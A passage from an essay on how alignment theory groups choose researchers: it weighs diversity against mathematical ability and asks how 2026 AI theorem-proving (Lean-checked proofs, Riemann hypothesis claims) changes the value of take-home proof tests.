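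The simulation is a closer match because it uses groups of nine and needs no clones. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023) lists some conditions under which a random group will be more varied than a group of experts, including a sufficiently rugged problem and many possible search methods. Conceptual work in alignment may well be rugged, since a small change can make a promising proposal useless.

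Mathematical work looks more like the smooth case. Mathematical maturity carries over from one problem to the next, so people who have it are experts in Grim and colleagues' sense. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) reviews earlier findings that ability tends to matter more than diversity on hard technical or mathematical problems, while diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity. A group that mostly proves theorems therefore has less to gain from diversity than one that is still looking for the right question.

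A simpler argument for variety doesn't need the Hong–Page model. Suppose five mathematicians are checking a proposal that contains one mathematical flaw and one conceptual flaw. Each independently has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the mathematical flaw and a 20 per cent chance of noticing the conceptual one. Suppose a philosopher then replaces one of them, and has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the mathematical flaw and a 60 per cent chance of noticing the conceptual one.

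| Team | Someone notices the mathematical flaw | Someone notices the conceptual flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Five mathematicians | 99.0% | 67.2% |
| Four mathematicians and a philosopher | 97.6% | 83.6% |

The fifth mathematician adds very little because the other four would nearly always catch the same mistake. But if each mathematician had a 50 per cent chance of noticing the conceptual flaw, five of them would catch it 96.9 per cent of the time, and bringing in the philosopher would raise this only to 97.5 per cent. The case for a mixed team depends on how often mathematicians overlook conceptual problems, which people also disagreed about when they discussed recruiting Terence Tao.

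The example assumes that the others believe the philosopher. If they dismiss an objection because it comes without a proof, they gain nothing from having hired someone who could make it. It also assumes that the mathematicians make independent mistakes. If they all overlook the same thing because they took the same courses, five of them may be little better than one.

Neither model justifies hiring at random. Thompson quotes Page's advice that an employer choosing 200 people from thousands should look for difference instead of simply taking the top scores, "provided the people are all smart". This advice is compatible with a minimum standard in mathematics, but it counts against ranking everyone above that standard by score, especially once a group already has several people with the same strengths. One MATS mentor, who leads a stream on reverse-engineering neural networks, wrote that he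 had chosen candidates with varying strengths in a past round and thought it "worked quite well", though this is only his impression, with no comparison group.

### The case for hiring similar people

One argument for a mathematical screen is that a shared background makes communication easier. In the relay model, one solver hands over to the next without effort. In a real group, a mathematician who finds that some quantities are uncorrelated but not independent can explain this to another mathematician in one sentence, while a colleague from another field may need half an hour of explanation. Misunderstandings can also last for weeks when two people use the same word differently.

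Hiring one person with different training probably adds only a modest amount of time spent on explanation. In a team of five, if that person and each of the four colleagues spend an extra hour a week explaining things to each other, the team loses eight of its roughly 200 working hours, or 4 per cent. If all five come from different fields, there are ten such pairs and the loss rises to 10 per cent. This favours having one or two people with different training over having everyone come from a different field.

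Mathematics also contains many ways of thinking. ARC's circle includes people trained in set theory, number theory and complexity theory, as well as a collaborator, Mike Winer, trained in statistical physics. A complexity theorist asked to estimate the permanent of a matrix might try to prove that no fast method exists, whereas a physicist might study typical matrices and ignore the rare exceptions. Counting degrees makes such a group look more uniform than it is. Even so, its members may all accept a question that a philosopher would challenge.

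The defenders' best argument is that a field can be varied even if each group in it is not. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated people solving problems together. In their simulations, mixing people with different abilities always worked best, but grouping people with similar knowledge worked best in the long run because it preserved more variety across the network. If everyone mixes from the start, a distinctive approach may disappear before anyone has developed it enough to be useful.

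For alignment, this finding suggests that ARC could reasonably hire mathematicians while other groups hire philosophers or experimenters, provided that the groups exchange results. The finding is harder to apply to a screen for mathematical maturity, which is partly knowledge and partly ability.

It also requires the other groups to exist. Someone who is good at training models has many potential employers, while a conceptual thinker who neither proves theorems nor trains models has far fewer. MATS says it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook", and its streams on multi-agent intelligence, AI welfare and conceptual reasoning are open to such people. But those are ten-week fellowships, and a fellow who does well still has to find a permanent job.

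## What AI systems that prove theorems change

During 2026, AI systems began to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Groups that select people for mathematical ability therefore need to know whether the ability to prove theorems is still scarce, and whether they can still learn much about applicants from proofs written at home. If theory groups no longer needed people to write proofs, conceptual thinkers would have more possible employers.

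### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

In May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the problem simple to explain but mathematically deep. By 1 August OpenAI had announced further results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, at the prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, but Willison (2026) points out that it didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

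Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems in a fixed-budget run on Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős problems. If OpenAI's own attempts had succeeded at the same rate and cost $2,000 each, each solved problem would have cost an average of $68,000, including failed attempts. That is probably still cheaper than employing a mathematician for a year. Models do far better on problems with known answers, and in September Epoch AI declared Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of these, saturated.

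On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which contain 377 results according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Almost all the results came from a simple prompt. Many had proofs in Lean, which software can check step by step, but others did not. Some of the problems may have been easier than they looked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed.

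That explanation is less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that generations of mathematicians had tried to prove. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. They had worked on it for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that as recently as October, Tao had expected no solution before 2050.

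Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who used no AI, so people may have been able to solve the problem without it.

If a problem is precise and somebody will pay to attack it, a proof is much easier to get than it was a year ago. A small theory group still can't rely on getting one, because several of the best results came from models that OpenAI had not released, and even a very strong model failed on 66 of Epoch AI's 68 open problems.

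### What proof-checking software leaves to people

Checking a proof used to require mathematical maturity, but Lean now does much of the checking. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading every formal proof that OpenAI had provided and confirming that each was internally consistent, without understanding any of them. However, Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement it contains, so someone must still decide whether that statement is the one people care about.

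For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy, because experts had already vetted a formal statement of it in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) describe putting that statement in a separate file and using two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly it. They also ran several proof checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

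OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, caused more confusion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. Another OpenAI result was about the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists had to check that the formal version, about a million lines long, matched the real problem. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they say "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

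Alignment theory has no comparable stock of agreed statements. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, for example, an answer is honest if the agent thinks no other answer is more probable. An agent that knows nothing considers every answer equally probable, so any answer it gives meets this condition. A careless group could therefore prove in Lean that its training method always produces honest agents, even if those agents knew nothing. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by also requiring the agent to perform optimally, but a proof checker would not have shown that this requirement was needed.

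To notice such a gap, a person needs to be comfortable with definitions and understand clearly what the definition is for, but doesn't need to have proved original theorems.

### Two views of which skill becomes scarce

Some people conclude that proofs are becoming easy to produce, so the advantage passes to those who choose and state problems well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, writes that getting a result often takes only asking the right question and leaving the model to work on it. The opening post of the LessWrong discussion *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* describes academics' alarm at news that amateurs are getting career-defining theorems by asking GPT for them.

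Others conclude that mathematical maturity matters more now, because someone has to pose precise questions and judge the answers. One participant in the same discussion replied that the big breakthroughs have so far come from strong professionals.

Alpöge is the best example. In the announcement that Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re*, he says he had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He had Claude start by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, then guided it to the right version of the full problem, after which it far outpaced him. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes him admitting that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

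However, Alpöge also works for the company that makes Claude. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, says he doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill in using AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power, though he supposes it is some of both. OpenAI's October results suggest that steering the AI matters little for many problems. But those models had a huge supply of questions that mathematicians had already made precise, often decades earlier, and alignment theory has far fewer such questions.

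The two views have different implications for hiring, as the three applicants from the example of Demski's rule illustrate. Applicant A scored 9 for mathematics and 2 for philosophy, B scored 5 for both, and C scored 2 and 9. Fit was the product of the two scores. AI might raise everybody's effective mathematics score to at least 8, or it might multiply each person's existing mathematics score by 1.5.

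| Applicant | Fit without AI | Fit if AI sets a minimum of 8 | Fit if AI multiplies mathematics by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| B | 25 | 40 | 37.5 |
| C | 18 | 72 | 27 |

If AI sets a minimum mathematics score, C, whom a mathematical screen would reject first, becomes by far the best applicant. If it multiplies everyone's score, everyone gains but the ranking stays the same. Lean makes the first case more realistic, since C can now check whether a proof is valid without following it. The gap in the definition of honesty supports the second, because someone with a mathematics score of 2 might not notice that the formal statement left out competence. Which case holds may also depend on the research agenda. If an agenda's definitions are settled, C could rely on software for most of the mathematics, but the agenda would also have less need for C's talent for finding the right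 question.

### Whether AI systems can choose and judge research

C's advantage would disappear if AI systems also became better than people at choosing problems. Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using questions from unpublished machine learning research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general limit, and the authors might have been reluctant to accept any approach that differed from their own.

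In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported a much better result on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They had agents develop methods for correcting ten alignment failures, including deception. They scored each method by how much of the original model's shortfall from a perfect safety score it removed, so raising the score from 60 to 90 per cent would count as three-quarters. The best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit of the model's behaviour in multi-turn conversations.

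In that study, people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to convince human experts. The difference in results suggests that AI systems do best when success has a score, and Lean provides one by checking whether a proof is correct. If so, conceptual work is safe from automation only as long as nobody finds a good way to score it.

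It's also unclear how much conceptual work AI systems can already do inside mathematics. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, but at first glance he thought Alpöge and Claude had used "completely different ingredients". Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that his colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the new proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

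### How theory groups are responding

ARC wants to automate as much of its technical work as it can. Paul Christiano, who returned as its executive director in 2026, advertised for an "automation lead" in *Returning to ARC*. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and this engineer would build them better tools, secure access to models and computing power, and make sure ARC automated itself as quickly as possible. On its hiring page, ARC is more tentative about hiring automation engineers and does not say whether or when it would.

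ARC is still hiring researchers and has not concluded that it needs fewer theorists. Christiano planned to open another hiring round within months. He thinks AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term. If so, a shortage of human attention would hold back any ambitious project that people had not already systematised, and ARC would need people who can break a vague project into parts precise enough to hand to a model. This work is close to formalisation and requires both mathematical and conceptual skill.

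Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, has used AI to produce problems rather than solve them. In a 2024 talk, *Math for AI Safety*, he suggested research directions that might help align future systems. While he was writing a survey to draw mathematicians into the field, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems across eight research agendas. He has put them online for mathematicians to work on together, as he explains in *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*.

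A list like this would have improved P.'s draft letter to Tao. But a mathematician new to alignment can't easily identify which problems in a 100-page collection are worth a year's work, and the models that wrote them may not be able to either. Levine describes the collection as very much a work in progress and has asked for feedback. Crossing out the irrelevant problems would be valuable conceptual work, even though it involves no proofs.

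Iliad replied light-heartedly that Claude could "fill in the rest," which assumes that students can pick up missing mathematics during the course with AI's help. If they can, there is less reason to test them on it when they apply.

### Whether a take-home proof still measures the applicant

A current AI system could almost certainly answer part (a) of the question about permanents, which uses a standard method. An unfamiliar question offers little more protection. First Proof, a challenge for AI systems, consists of ten research problems whose solutions had never been published. OpenAI's early attempts involved much improvised human prompting, but the company now believes it can handle such problems with a simple prompting strategy, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. ARC's original take-home puzzles were far easier than the First Proof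 problems.

A small share of dishonest applicants can make an entry test much less useful. In the earlier example of a test with a validity of 0.33, 200 of 1,000 applicants passed, including 39 of the best 100 researchers. Suppose 100 applicants, no better or worse than the others on average, secretly submit flawless AI solutions and take half the places. An honest applicant in the best tenth then has a 25 per cent chance of passing instead of 39 per cent. If 200 people cheat, they fill every place, and the selection is no better than random.

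Mathcamp, a summer programme for school students, admits people partly on a proof-based quiz done at home over a long period. Its *Instructions* (2026) asks for the first time for the solution, the scratchwork and a list of the resources used for each problem. Scratchwork includes failed ideas, miscalculations, computer code and photographs of whiteboards. Students upload it as they go, so every piece has a time stamp, and they are told not to tidy it up. Correct answers without justification still count for very little.

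Mathcamp's *Policy on Getting Help* bans AI tools completely, even for writing code. Students may use textbooks, computer algebra systems and programs they write themselves, as long as they cite outside sources. Anyone caught cheating can never attend.

Time-stamped scratchwork makes cheating more laborious but not impossible, since a determined student could ask a model for plausible wrong turns and copy them out by hand over several days. Its greater value to an employer may be that it contains good evidence of judgement that a finished proof leaves out. On the question about the permanent, for example, it might show that an applicant first assumed the products were independent, then tried a 3 by 3 matrix and realised that they weren't.

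Other competitions allow AI and ask people to declare it. The *Contest AI Policy* of COMAP, an educational organisation, lets teams in its mathematical modelling contest use AI tools if they add a report with the exact wording of each query and the complete output. This report has no page limit and doesn't count towards the solution's 25-page limit. MIT's *AI use*, a guide for young researchers, notes that two American science competitions let entrants use AI in research projects if they disclose it, but warn them against using it to answer application questions.

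No alignment theory group appears to have announced a change to a proof test because of AI, and ARC's hiring page doesn't specify whether applicants may use AI. The test formats such a group could choose measure different things.

| Format | What it mainly measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home test with AI banned | Unaided proof, if applicants are honest | The employer can't enforce the ban |
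| Take-home test with scratchwork | Unaided proof and how the applicant explores | A patient cheat can fake the scratchwork |
| Supervised written test | Unaided proof under time pressure | Slow thinkers do worse, and someone must supervise |
| Oral examination | Understanding, and response to objections | It uses researchers' time and penalises nervous speakers |
| Task with AI permitted | Directing AI and judging its answers | A good model may hide a weak applicant |

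An oral examination can begin with a solution the applicant prepared at home with any help they liked. For the permanent question, the examiner might ask what changes if the coin is biased, so that each entry has mean m instead of 0. When two terms of the permanent share no entries, their product no longer averages to 0, because each entry appears only once and contributes a factor of m. For a 2 by 2 matrix, the mean of the squared permanent rises from 2 to 2 + 2m⁴. Within a minute or two, an applicant who understood the original argument can find the step that fails, while one who copied it may not know where to look. ARC could ask such questions during the day of interviews it has held for applicants, without adding another stage.

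A task that permits AI is closest to how ARC's researchers now work. An employer could give applicants a model's proof that a training method produces honest agents, using a definition of honest agents that omits competence, and ask whether they would rely on the result. The employer should give everyone the same model and budget to avoid rewarding those who can afford better tools. Applicants could also ask the model to find the flaw, and if it usually succeeded, the employer would need a harder exercise. Nobody yet knows how well such tasks predict research performance.

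A supervised test without AI may remain useful even to a group that lets AI write all its proofs. If mathematical skill is a good sign of other abilities, as some employers believe, an unaided proof can still be evidence of those abilities. But an employer that wants only proofs has little reason to care whether the applicant can write them alone.

Requiring applicants to have proved an original theorem has a similar problem. A non-trivial theorem from 2021 is good evidence that its author could prove one, but a theorem from late 2026 may partly reflect access to a strong model. Discounting recent theorems would favour people who began their careers earlier. Kosoy, or anyone else who asks for such a record, could instead ask applicants to explain why their theorem is true and what would fail without one of its assumptions.
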